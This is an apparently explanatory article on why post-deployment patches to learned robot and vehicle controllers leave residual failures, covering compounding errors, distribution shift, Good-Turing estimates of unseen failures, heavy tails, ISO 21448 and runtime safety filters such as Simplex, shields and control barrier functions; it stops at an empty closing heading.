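# Why fixes added after deployment cannot cover every unforeseen situation for a learned controller

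## Learned controllers and what is added to them after deployment

A learned controller is a component, trained from data, that repeatedly turns observations into actions. A robotaxi's driving software can contain one, and so can a robot arm that picks parts out of a bin. The controller's decision rule, called a policy, maps sensor readings to motor commands. Engineers train policies mostly for tasks where nobody can write out the right action for every case in advance. For the same reason, nobody can list in advance every case in which a trained policy will go wrong.

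When a controller fails in service, its makers usually keep it and patch it. A patch is any change made after deployment to stop a failure. It can add a rule, retune the controller, add a monitor that switches to a safer behaviour, or limit where the system operates. Robotaxi companies have filed software recalls for such changes. A good patch stops the failure that prompted it and often a few related ones. How many more it stops depends on where in the system it is applied and on what has changed since training.

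In an invented example, a small delivery robot carries parcels along the pavements of one town. Its steering policy is a neural network trained on recordings of people driving the same robot by remote control, mostly on dry days. After some failures in the first months, the company added a rule that brakes the robot whenever a range sensor detects something less than a metre ahead. It also added a detector that raises an alarm when the camera image looks unlike the training images. After an alarm, the robot stops and calls a remote operator.

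### The control loop

Several times a second, the camera takes an image, the policy computes a command from it, and the wheels carry out the command. This moves the robot slightly, so the camera takes the next image from a new position. At step t, the world is in state xₜ, the sensors give an observation oₜ, the policy π picks the action aₜ = π(oₜ), and the world moves to state xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ), where f is called the dynamics.

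Because of this loop, a controller's errors affect its next input, unlike those of a program that labels photographs. If the robot drifts ten centimetres towards the kerb, the camera shows the kerb from an angle that the human operators rarely recorded, and the next command is more likely to be wrong as well.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) analyzed how errors accumulate when a policy learns by copying an expert. If the policy errs with probability ε per step on the states that the expert visits, its first error can come at any of T steps. In the worst case, every later action is also wrong, because the demonstrations contain nothing like the states that follow. The expected number of errors can therefore grow as T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a run of 100 steps, this bound is 10 errors, compared with an average of 0.1 if an error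 at one step did not affect later steps.

DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, partly remedies this. The learned policy drives, the expert supplies the right action for each state the policy reaches, and the engineers retrain on everything collected so far. The extra loss then grows only as uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. This u is small if the expert can recover within a few steps, but not if the robot has already tipped off the kerb.

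Researchers disagree about how badly errors compound without such help. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the error need not grow with the length of the task if training uses a logarithmic loss, the total payoff stays within a fixed range, and the set of candidate policies includes the expert's and has limited complexity. Their experimental results with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game were consistent with this. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reply that the proof requires a kind of match with the expert that deterministic policies cannot achieve when actions are continuous. A learned steering angle, unlike a chess move, will always differ slightly from the expert's.

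For continuous actions, they prove a much worse result. Even where the dynamics damp out disturbances, a smooth, deterministic imitator can suffer an error that exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. In the proof, the learner faces two possible worlds, each with its own expert, and has too little data to tell them apart. Each expert's behaviour stabilises its own world but not the other, so a faithful copy risks destabilising the world it is really in. On a system the researchers built to be hard in this way, sending no commands at all eventually did better than every learned policy they tried.

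That system is a worst case, and the same paper describes ways to avoid the problem, such as demonstrations that cover a wide spread of states, or policies that commit to several actions at a time. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that in robot-manipulation tests, compounding errors partly explained why robots benefit from committing to long action sequences, but the policies' short memory explained more. Compounding is thus a real effect, but its size varies a great deal with the task and the training. However, Simchowitz and colleagues show that when a system's dynamics are unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can rule out exponential growth in errors.

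All these results are for a fixed environment, where the learner works under the same dynamics as the expert and only its own errors cause a shift. Deployment adds shifts that come from other sources.

### Changed inputs, changed dynamics, new situations

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a controller was trained on and those it operates in after deployment. An input or situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training distribution would rarely or never produce it. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a delivery drone to show how much these shifts can differ from one another.

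If engineers train the drone's vision model on daytime images and then fly the drone at night, the images are different, but the streets and the right answers are the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and correct output stays the same.

If the drone's actuators wear out, its dynamics change, so the same command produces a different movement. A learned model of the drone's motion can then become dangerously inaccurate. The camera images may still look normal, so a monitor that relies only on the camera could miss the change.

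The third kind is a situation for which the training data contain no correct response. *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (Maguire, Ketz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a factory worker who puts a hand into the workspace of a vision-guided robot arm. Better lighting or new motors would not help, because the arm's training never included hands.

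Other classifications use different criteria. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts shifts by the part of the mathematical model that changes, such as the starting state, the dynamics or the reward. The robot benchmark *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) sorts them by timing, with 22 shifts present from the start and 20 that begin during the task, such as camera failures and objects that move. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) isolate mid-task shifts by running each task twice with identical actions up to a chosen moment, then changing one thing in one run.

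After deployment, shifts in operating conditions tend to persist. Sinha and colleagues point out that engineers shuffle images from many trips and many kinds of weather when they train a perception model, but a vehicle on a single trip will probably meet only one kind of weather. If the model handles that weather poorly, its errors come in a long run instead of being scattered, and a control loop that could recover from one bad command may not recover from fifty in a row.

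A learned controller can handle some out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and fail on some familiar ones, so the limits of its training data are only a rough guide to where it works. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three regions that people often confuse. The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. The training distribution covers the conditions that the data represent. The model scope is the set of inputs for which the model gives the right answer.

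The first two regions can also differ. Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 synthetic training images for a system that finds the runway as an aircraft lands. Only about 64% fell within the position and angle limits that the team used to represent the operational design domain.

### Where each patch attaches

An added rule sits between the policy and the motors. The robot's braking rule leaves the policy unchanged but overrides its command when the range sensor gives a low enough reading. A safety filter is more elaborate. It checks each proposed action against a model of the dynamics and replaces any that fail. Both require someone to have identified the danger beforehand and found a sensor that measures it. Maguire and colleagues raise this objection to methods that keep an agent inside predefined "safe" regions, since an event that nobody allowed for when defining the region can still do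 harm.

Retuning changes the policy itself. The company might collect recordings of the corners where the robot failed and train the network further on them. This adds no new part to the loop, but it may change any command the network gives, including in places where the robot used to work. Retuning also comes late because, as Maguire and colleagues note, retraining takes time and repeated encounters with the new event, and the robot needs some way to get through those encounters in the meantime.

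A monitor with a fallback reads the observations, and sometimes the policy's internal signals or proposed actions, and takes control away from the policy when it raises an alarm. In the emergency module that Maguire and colleagues built for a simulated car, a second network reconstructs each camera image, and the module treats a large mismatch between the image and its reconstruction as a sign of novelty. It then replaces the policy's actions for a fixed number of steps. The delivery robot's fallback is simpler, since it only stops and calls for help. Both designs assume that trouble shows up in the monitored signal and that the fallback is safer than the policy at that moment. Sinha and colleagues warn about the second assumption with the example of a drone that lands on a busy road because its monitor raised an alarm.

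The fourth kind of patch is a limit on operation, which determines from outside the loop whether the loop runs at all. It narrows the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system "is specifically designed to function" according to SAE J3016, the usual reference for driving-automation terms. For example, the company might forbid trips after dark. Guidance from the University of York recommends further restrictions where developers cannot show sufficient safety within the existing ones. It also requires the vehicle to detect when the conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state. A written limit therefore needs a monitor if conditions can change during a trip. According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), research has moved from treating the operational design domain as a fixed description towards using it as an input for monitoring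 and fallback decisions while the vehicle drives.

### Coverage and the uncovered remainder

Comparing such different patches requires a common measure. A situation is everything about a trip that the robot does not control, including the route, the weather, the state of its wheels and the people it meets. A single camera image is too small a unit because an error in one image may cause damage many steps later. The service distribution P gives the probability of each situation in actual use.

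Let F be the set of situations in which the unpatched controller fails, and A the set that the patches handle safely. Let N be the set of situations in which the controller alone would have coped but the patched system fails. Then:

Coverage = P(F ∩ A) / P(F)

Uncovered remainder = P(F outside A) + P(N)

Coverage is the share of the original failures that the patches catch and handle safely, weighted by how often each failure arises. The uncovered remainder is the probability of failure with all the patches in place, including failures the patches cause. The patches improve safety only if P(F ∩ A), the probability of an original failure that they catch and handle safely, is larger than P(N), the probability of a new failure that they cause. If the outcome is partly random, a probability of failure replaces set membership, and the rest stays the same.

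*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines closely related quantities for monitors. Residual Hazard compares the monitored system with one whose perception is perfect, averaged over the operational design domain. If a safe outcome scores 1, an unsafe one scores 0, and perfect perception always leads to safety, Residual Hazard equals the uncovered remainder. Under the same assumptions, Safety Gain equals P(F ∩ A) − P(N), which can be negative. The paper counts lost usefulness separately, as Availability Cost. Most false alarms, meaning alarms raised when the controller would have coped, belong in that category. For example, a needless stop on an empty pavement delays a parcel but hurts nobody. The same stop in the middle of a road can be a failure, in which case it counts in N.

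Both terms of the remainder depend on P. The table gives invented figures for the delivery robot in two seasons, with the same controller and patches.

| Situation | Summer, per 10,000 trips | Winter, per 10,000 trips | Controller alone | With patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps into the path | 60 | 40 | Fails | Braking rule stops the robot in time |
| Unfamiliar roadworks barrier | 30 | 20 | Fails | Detector raises an alarm, robot stops |
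| Slippery pavement | 10 | 140 | Fails | Fails: the image looks ordinary |
| Low sun at a road crossing | 5 | 20 | Copes | Fails: a false alarm stops the robot in the road |
| All other trips | 9,895 | 9,780 | Copes | Copes |

In summer the controller alone would fail on 100 trips in 10,000. The patches handle 90 of those, so coverage is 90% and the uncovered remainder is 10 + 5 = 15 trips, or 0.15%. In winter the controller alone would fail on 200 trips in 10,000, and the patches handle 60 of those. Coverage drops to 30% and the remainder rises to 140 + 20 = 160 trips, or 1.6%. The controller's own failure rate doubles, but the remainder grows more than tenfold. A coverage figure measured correctly in August would therefore be badly wrong if a company quoted it in January.

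Real companies have no such table, because they do not know all the rows, let alone their frequencies. Guerin and colleagues observe that the boundaries of the operational design domain are unknown beforehand, and that this lack of a specification was the reason for using machine learning. Evaluators instead use a labelled test set and assume that it represents the conditions in service, which needs strong justification. Sinha and colleagues call provable safety guarantees for autonomous systems "virtually unattainable" without restrictive assumptions, because engineers generally cannot identify everything in the environment that affects the learned parts.

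Safety standards for road vehicles make some allowance for unforeseen situations. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises ISO 21448 as requiring developers to show before release that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets a stated criterion. They must then keep monitoring in the field, for example to check whether the estimate made at release was accurate. This is sensible, but it leaves open how to estimate the frequency of scenarios that nobody has yet identified.

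The service distribution also changes for reasons other than the weather. The company may expand to a second town, or customers may start ordering at night. The system itself also causes some of the changes. Sinha and colleagues describe a drone that gathers data on how others around it behave while it flies slowly and cautiously. If it later relies on those data to fly aggressively, it gets into situations that they do not represent. Patches can have a similar effect. If pedestrians learn that the delivery robot always brakes for them, more of them may step in front of it, and the braking rule will then operate in a different mix of situations from the one the company tested it in.

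## How much failure remains after every observed failure is fixed

Suppose the delivery robot's company noticed every failure, fixed it perfectly the same day, and never caused a new one. The robot would still fail sometimes, because the company can only fix failures that have already happened.

### Failures that have not happened yet

A failure type is a group of situations that a single fix handles. Type i occurs on a given trip with probability pᵢ. For simplicity, we assume that trips are independent and that no trip involves more than one type, so the failure rate before any fixes is the sum of all the pᵢ.

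The chance that type i does not occur in n trips is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. If it has not occurred, nobody has fixed it, and it still adds pᵢ to the failure rate. If it has occurred, it adds nothing. Its expected contribution is therefore pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, and the expected remainder is the sum over all types:

R(n) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) gives the same expression for the missing mass, the probability that the next draw from a population belongs to a class absent from the sample. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−np), and *The Statistical Compass* (2026) uses this approximation for equally likely types.

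For example, suppose the robot has 10 common failure types that each occur once in 10,000 trips, and 1,000 rare types that each occur once in 1,000,000 trips. Each group adds 0.001 to the failure rate, so the robot initially fails on 0.002 of its trips. After a million trips, each common type has occurred about 100 times, and the company has almost certainly fixed all ten. Each rare type has a probability of e⁻¹, or about 37%, of not having occurred yet, so the expected remaining failure rate is 1,000 × 0.000001 × 0.37, or about 0.00037. After two million trips, the probability drops to e⁻², or about 14%, and the expected remaining failure rate drops to about 0.00014.

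The early fixes remove far more failures than the later ones. Ten fixes for the common types remove 1,000 failures per million trips. Over the first million trips, the company also expects to make about 632 fixes for rare types, which together remove only about 632 failures per million trips.

### Estimating the remainder from failures that occurred once

Without the probabilities, the company cannot calculate R(n) directly, but it can estimate it from its records. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of types that occurred exactly once, divided by the number of trips.

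This works because type i occurs exactly once in n trips with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing over all types and dividing by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected remainder after n − 1 trips. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, by at most 2/(n + 1) according to Lee and Böhme. In the example, about 368 rare types occur exactly once in the first million trips. Dividing by a million gives 0.00037, which matches the remainder. After two million trips, about 271 types have occurred exactly once, which gives 0.00014.

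If the company perfectly fixed each type of failure after it first occurred, all 642 types in its records would appear to have occurred only once, and the estimate would be 0.00064. The company therefore has to keep counting the trips on which a patch prevented a repeat.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to software testing, using a fuzzer, a program that feeds randomly altered inputs to another program. The fuzzer tested a widely used image-decoding library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths through the code had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. Twelve hours later, it was about 0.8 in a million. No input had crashed the library, and a new kind of crash would count as a new path, so the estimated chance that the next input would reveal one was no higher than these figures. The time since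 the last discovery, which the fuzzer displayed by default, was a much worse guide because it often changed several times a minute, by a factor of up to 10,000. A robot company should be equally wary of treating a month without new failures as evidence that few remain.

An estimate of the remaining failure probability can be too low, especially if the company checks it every week and stops testing as soon as it looks good enough, because the company will then tend to stop in a week when the estimate is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs an upper bound on this probability that holds at all points in testing simultaneously, with a confidence chosen in advance. The method also suits a developer who makes fixes during testing, since a failure can count as new whenever the existing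 fixes would not have dealt with it.

In a test on records of AI coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 categories, it took about 3,000 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10% per session. A robotaxi would need a far stricter threshold and correspondingly more trips. The guarantee also requires that testers have some chance of learning about every real failure. If a delivery robot regularly frightens cyclists and nobody reports it, testers will never count that failure.

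### Heavy tails

How fast the remaining failure rate falls depends on how rare the rare types are. In a second version of the example, half of the failure rate comes from 100,000 rare types that each occur once in 100 million trips. The ten common types and the initial failure rate are unchanged.

| Trips so far | Failures per million trips still expected, with 1,000 rare types | The same, with 100,000 very rare types |
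|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,358 | 1,368 |
| 100,000 | 905 | 999 |
| 1,000,000 | 368 | 990 |
| 2,000,000 | 135 | 980 |
| 10,000,000 | Fewer than 1 | 905 |

The second robot has a heavy tail: much of its failure probability is spread over a very large number of very rare types of failure. Once the company has fixed the ten common types, perfectly fixing every failure observed over ten million trips removes less than a tenth of the remaining failure probability.

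The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2018) made a similar comparison for autonomous vehicles in slides for a NASA workshop. Two vehicles each encounter an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first has 100 kinds of surprise, and a billion miles of testing reveals each about ten times. The second has 100,000 kinds, and the same testing reveals only 1% of them. Fixing those extends the distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles. The vehicles start with the same failure rate, but their test records can tell them apart. Without fixes, each would have about a thousand failures in a billion miles. The first vehicle's failures would be repeats of the same hundred kinds, while about 990 of the second vehicle's would each be the only one of its kind.

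These numbers are illustrative, and a heading in the slides has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". There are good reasons to expect a heavy tail in traffic, though. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) trace the problem to the rarity of safety-critical events combined with the high dimensionality of driving environments. Ten features of a street with four variants each give more than a million combinations, and many failures depend on a combination. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives the example of a person with a hand on a stop sign's pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the person may be a pedestrian, and the vehicle can go once the way is clear. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the vehicle must wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". This combination may be rare in training data even though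 pedestrians, poles and stop signs are common there.

A heavy tail also means that no number of trips fixed in advance is always enough. Li and colleagues note that for any number of tests, some distribution of failures has a tail heavy enough to keep the chance of a new failure close to 1. A useful bound therefore has to be based on the failures found in testing.

### What a clean record proves

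A simpler kind of evidence is a run of trips with no failures. If each trip independently has probability p of failure, the chance of n trips without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when np is 3. So after n trips without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

By this rule, 3,000 trips without a failure would show that the robot fails on fewer than one trip in 1,000. The robot could still have faults left to fix, because one with a remaining failure rate of 0.00037 per trip would complete 3,000 trips without a failure about a third of the time.

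*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the same reasoning to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 vehicles about 12.5 years of driving day and night. If deaths did occur, estimating their rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries and crashes are much more frequent, so a few million miles could be enough to assess them.

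This evidence applies only to the system and conditions that produced it. Strictly, a software update makes the robot a different system, so its count of clean trips restarts at zero. A company that makes 100,000 trips between updates could never show, from clean trips alone, that the current version fails on fewer than one trip in about 33,000. In the derivation of R(n), old trips still counted as evidence after hundreds of fixes only because each fix left everything else unchanged, and retraining a neural network doesn't guarantee that.

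Expanding to a new town changes the pᵢ. Suppose that after a million trips the company expands to a second town, where ten of the rare types that have never occurred are 100 times as frequent. The remainder rises from 0.00037 to about 0.00136, although the controller is the same. Li and colleagues prove that the probability of a new failure can never rise while testers keep sampling from one fixed distribution, but their result does not apply here because the expansion changes the distribution.

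They also show how to correct for a difference between test and service conditions by giving more weight to results from situations that will be more frequent in service. But the company must know the ratio of each situation's frequency in service to its frequency in testing, and that ratio must have an upper limit. If the second town has trams and the first has none, the ratio for situations with trams is infinite, and reweighting the trips from the first town cannot make up for the missing trips with trams.

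Some safety researchers think that counting miles alone is too pessimistic, since nobody puts a vehicle on the road without other reasons to trust it. A post titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on a system-safety mailing list makes this objection to Kalra and Paddock and proposes asking how much failure-free driving adds to developers' existing confidence. This is more realistic, but as the post acknowledges, the result depends heavily on that earlier confidence, and strong claims are still hard to prove.

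### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 is the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system's intended function falls short. It divides scenarios into four areas by whether developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the robot stops for a pedestrian, as in its tests | Area 2: the robot hits a type of barrier that the company is still working on |
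| **Unknown** | Area 4: the robot copes with a street parade that nobody planned for | Area 3: the robot would fail on a surface that it has not yet met |

Discovering a failure moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2, and a successful fix moves it to area 1. For the company that fixes everything immediately, area 2 is always empty, and R(n) is the expected probability of area 3. After a million trips in the first example, about 368 of the original 1,010 failure types remain, and together they account for about 18% of the original failure rate.

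To show that the risk from area 3 is acceptable, developers need a way to judge how many of the possible situations they have tested. *SCOUT* (2025) defines scenario coverage as how fully a dataset includes the possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the operational design domain, and notes that exposing a system to every unsafe event is usually impractical. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) sets a more manageable goal. It combines 21 driving behaviours with the parameters of the operating conditions to generate families of test scenarios, and developers can then check which combinations they have tested.

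The result of such a check depends on how finely the developers divide situations into categories. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, tested this on 1,533 short recordings from body-worn motion sensors. Sorting the recordings by activity alone gave 14 categories, and adding the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement gave 78. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in categories with fewer than five recordings. The dataset is small, but the effect is general, because splitting a category can only reduce the number of examples in each part. A company could mark "roadworks at night" as covered after one successful trip and still have dozens of untested kinds of roadworks.

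### Fixes that generalise

Many failures share a cause, and fixing that cause can also prevent failures that nobody has seen. Koopman describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Adding training images of yellow clothing could plausibly help the system detect both people in raincoats and road workers in vests.

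If each fix in the first example covers ten of the rare types, the company in effect faces 100 types that each occur once in 100,000 trips. After a million trips, the expected remaining failure rate is less than one in ten million trips, compared with about one in 2,700 when every type needs its own fix.

The benefit is much smaller if only some failures are related. If half the rare types come in groups of ten and the other half are unrelated, the remainder after a million trips is about 0.00018, almost all of it from the unrelated half. Fixes that cover several types also help little when the tail is heavy. With the 100,000 very rare types, fixes that each cover ten types reduce the remainder after a million trips only from 990 to 905 failures per million.

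Koopman accepts part of this argument. In his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he expects that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations would help, but warns that a heavy tail could still defeat a cycle of driving, failing and fixing. He has since added that retraining sometimes fails to fix even the case that prompted it, citing reports of robotaxis and school buses. A company can measure whether its fixes generalise. If they do, the share of trips with a failure that no existing fix would have handled should fall faster than it would if each type of failure needed its own fix.

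### Searching for failures in simulation

Simulation can reveal failures before anyone is at risk, and it can produce rare situations often. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that turns descriptions such as "occlusion" or "narrow passage" into layouts for a simulator. The system flags a layout as an area 3 scenario if the vehicle's navigation software violates a safety limit during the run. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) covers several related methods, including one that samples interactions between features. These methods suit failures caused by unusual combinations of ordinary things, because a computer can try millions of them.

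Finding a failure does not show how often it would occur in service. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) scores each simulated run with a continuous measure of safety, such as the shortest time to collision, and estimates the probability that the score would fall below a threshold in standard traffic. Industry has adopted simulation for similar reasons. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, claims that brute force would take an infeasible number of tests, even in simulation, and offers its own AI tool, BreakPoint, as the solution.

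If a simulated trip reveals type i with probability qᵢ, the expected remainder after n real and m simulated trips is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ(1 − qᵢ)ᵐ. Suppose the simulator can reproduce 900 of the 1,000 rare types and makes each of them 100 times as frequent as on the street. After a million real trips and 100,000 simulated ones, the remainder is about 0.000037, a tenth of what it would be without simulation. Reaching that level without simulation would take about 3.3 million real trips.

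However, qᵢ is zero for the other 100 types, so further simulation has no effect on them. A simulator in which every pavement has the same grip will never reveal that the robot slides on wet leaves. If the simulator models friction incorrectly, the robot may cope in simulation and fail on the street. Errors in the simulated behaviour of pedestrians or drivers can also hide failures, and they distort any probability that the simulator produces. Böhme similarly notes that the statistical claims for his software tests hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate.

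The company can check the simulator by trying to reproduce each new failure that occurs on the street. If the simulator cannot reproduce one, it has probably missed other failures with the same cause.

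## Rules and safety filters around the controller

Fixing failures one type at a time leaves unfixed every type that has not yet occurred. A safety filter avoids part of this problem because its designers specify the harm to prevent and don't have to foresee every mistake that could cause it. If the delivery robot's policy steers towards a lamp post, a filter that prevents collisions can block the command whether the cause is glare, an odd shadow or a gap in the training data. One filter can therefore cover thousands of failure types, including some that have never been recorded.

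*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a system of this kind rescued a student pilot in May 2016. He passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly 9 g over Arizona, and the jet dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It would have done the same if the pilot had been awake and confused. The ground is an easy hazard to specify because it stays where it is, and engineers know very well how an F-16 rolls and climbs. Such a system is harder to design for a pavement, where people move and the grip changes.

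### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture dates from the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers while the systems ran. It combines an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple backup controller that engineers can verify, and a decision module that chooses between them.

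The delivery robot's backup could simply brake in a straight line. At each step, the decision module predicts where the policy's command would take the robot and checks whether the backup could still stop it in time from there. If so, the command goes to the wheels; otherwise, the backup takes over.

This check must consider future states as well as the present one. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which currently satisfy every safety constraint, from recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the system admissible forever. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer stop in time. A decision module that waits until the system reaches the edge of the admissible set will therefore act too late. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance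 Under Measurement Attack*, calls confusing the two sets a common error in applied work. To allow for movement between checks, designers often shrink the recoverable set by the maximum rate of change times the time between checks. A robot that moves at 1.5 m/s and checks ten times a second would need an extra 0.15 m.

The safety proof starts with the robot in a recoverable state. At each step, either the policy's command leads to another recoverable state, or the backup takes over from the current recoverable state. The proof makes no assumptions about the learned controller, so it holds for a neural network of any size, however it was trained.

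A later version, described in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), checks the backup's commands during operation, so engineers don't have to verify the backup in advance and can even use a second neural network for it. In the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently once it has taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control to the learned controller, and also retrains that controller after it has proposed unsafe actions.

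### Shields

A shield applies the same idea to a finite set of states and actions. Engineers write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the robot never enters an occupied cell". They also supply an abstract model of what can happen after each action. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes how software turns these two inputs into a game. The robot chooses an action, and the environment responds in any way the model allows. The software finds every state from which the environment can force a violation, and the shield permits only actions that avoid those states.

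For example, suppose the robot moves along a row of cells at 0, 1 or 2 cells per step, and can change its speed by at most 1 per step. If it is moving at speed 2 with no free cell between it and an obstacle, it must move at least one cell further, so it will collide. Now suppose it is moving at speed 1 with two free cells ahead. Speeding up to 2 would take it to the last free cell without a collision, but would make one unavoidable on the next step, so the shield blocks the command. With three free cells ahead, the shield would allow it.

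A pre-shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from, while a post-shield lets the policy choose and replaces an unsafe choice. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the method's main drawback is that somebody has to provide at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe.

The model also has to be small enough to analyse. Könighofer and colleagues report that computing a shield in advance becomes impractical in large environments, and that one method for computing it during operation gives no upper limit on the time needed. That method suits systems that can pause for an answer. Where chance makes strict safety impossible, a probabilistic shield blocks actions whose estimated probability of keeping to the rule is too low. Researchers have built such shields for 31 Atari games, using a limited look-ahead.

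### Control barrier functions

Speeds and steering angles vary continuously, so a complete list of states is rarely practical. A control barrier function h(x) gives each state x a number, which is zero or positive where the filter must keep the system and negative elsewhere. Let ḣ(x, a) be the rate at which h changes under action a. The filter requires

ḣ(x, a) ≥ −γh(x)

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. Close to it, h may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, h can never drop below h(0)e^(−γt), so a system that starts with h ≥ 0 keeps it that way.

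At each step, the filter takes the policy's proposal a_π and solves an optimisation problem:

Minimise ‖a − a_π‖² over all a in U, subject to ḣ(x, a) ≥ −γh(x)

Here U is the set of actions that the motors and brakes can carry out. The filter leaves a proposed action unchanged if it meets the condition and otherwise replaces it with the closest action that does. If the system's motion depends linearly on the action, finding that closest action is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly.

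For braking, a natural choice of h is the distance that would be left after a full stop. Let d be the distance to a stationary obstacle, v the speed, μ the coefficient of friction between tyre and ground, and g the acceleration due to gravity. Full braking slows the robot at a rate of μg, so it needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop, and h = d − v²/(2μg). Substituting this into the condition gives an upper limit on the robot's acceleration:

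a ≤ μg(γh/v − 1)

At h = 0, the limit is −μg, which is full braking. With γ = 2 per second and μ = 0.7, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s may accelerate at up to 0.8 m/s² when it is one metre from the obstacle. At half a metre, it must brake at 3.8 m/s² or harder.

### Replacing the controller

These proofs do not refer to the learned controller, so a company might be able to retrain it every week without repeating the safety case. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when this is possible. They treat all three designs as special cases of a gate, which admits or rejects proposed actions and switches to a fallback when it admits none.

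A safety filter that tests each action separately can fail when the controller changes. Suppose the filter admits 5% of unsafe actions, and a new policy responds to each rejection by proposing another action. If all its proposals are unsafe and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40% after ten proposals and 92% after fifty. This can happen without an attacker, because many planners generate candidates until one passes.

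Wan and colleagues' remedy is to have the gate certify a whole set of actions and control the probability that the set contains any unsafe action. They prove that only this approach can limit the chance of executing an unsafe proposal for every possible controller. Limiting safety violations also requires a certified fallback and a guarantee that the controller cannot bypass the gate. Skipping the check whenever the policy reports high confidence would be a bypass, since a bad policy can report high confidence all the time.

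Under these conditions, the probability of a violation is at most the sum of three terms: the chance that the state estimate is ever wrong, the chance of errors in computing the permitted set, and the risk left over in the design-time safety case. None of these terms depends on the controller, so the company can swap policies in the middle of a trip and keep the guarantee. But all three can depend on the environment, so if the company moves the robot to a town where the pavements ice over, the old safety case may no longer apply.

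### An incomplete rule

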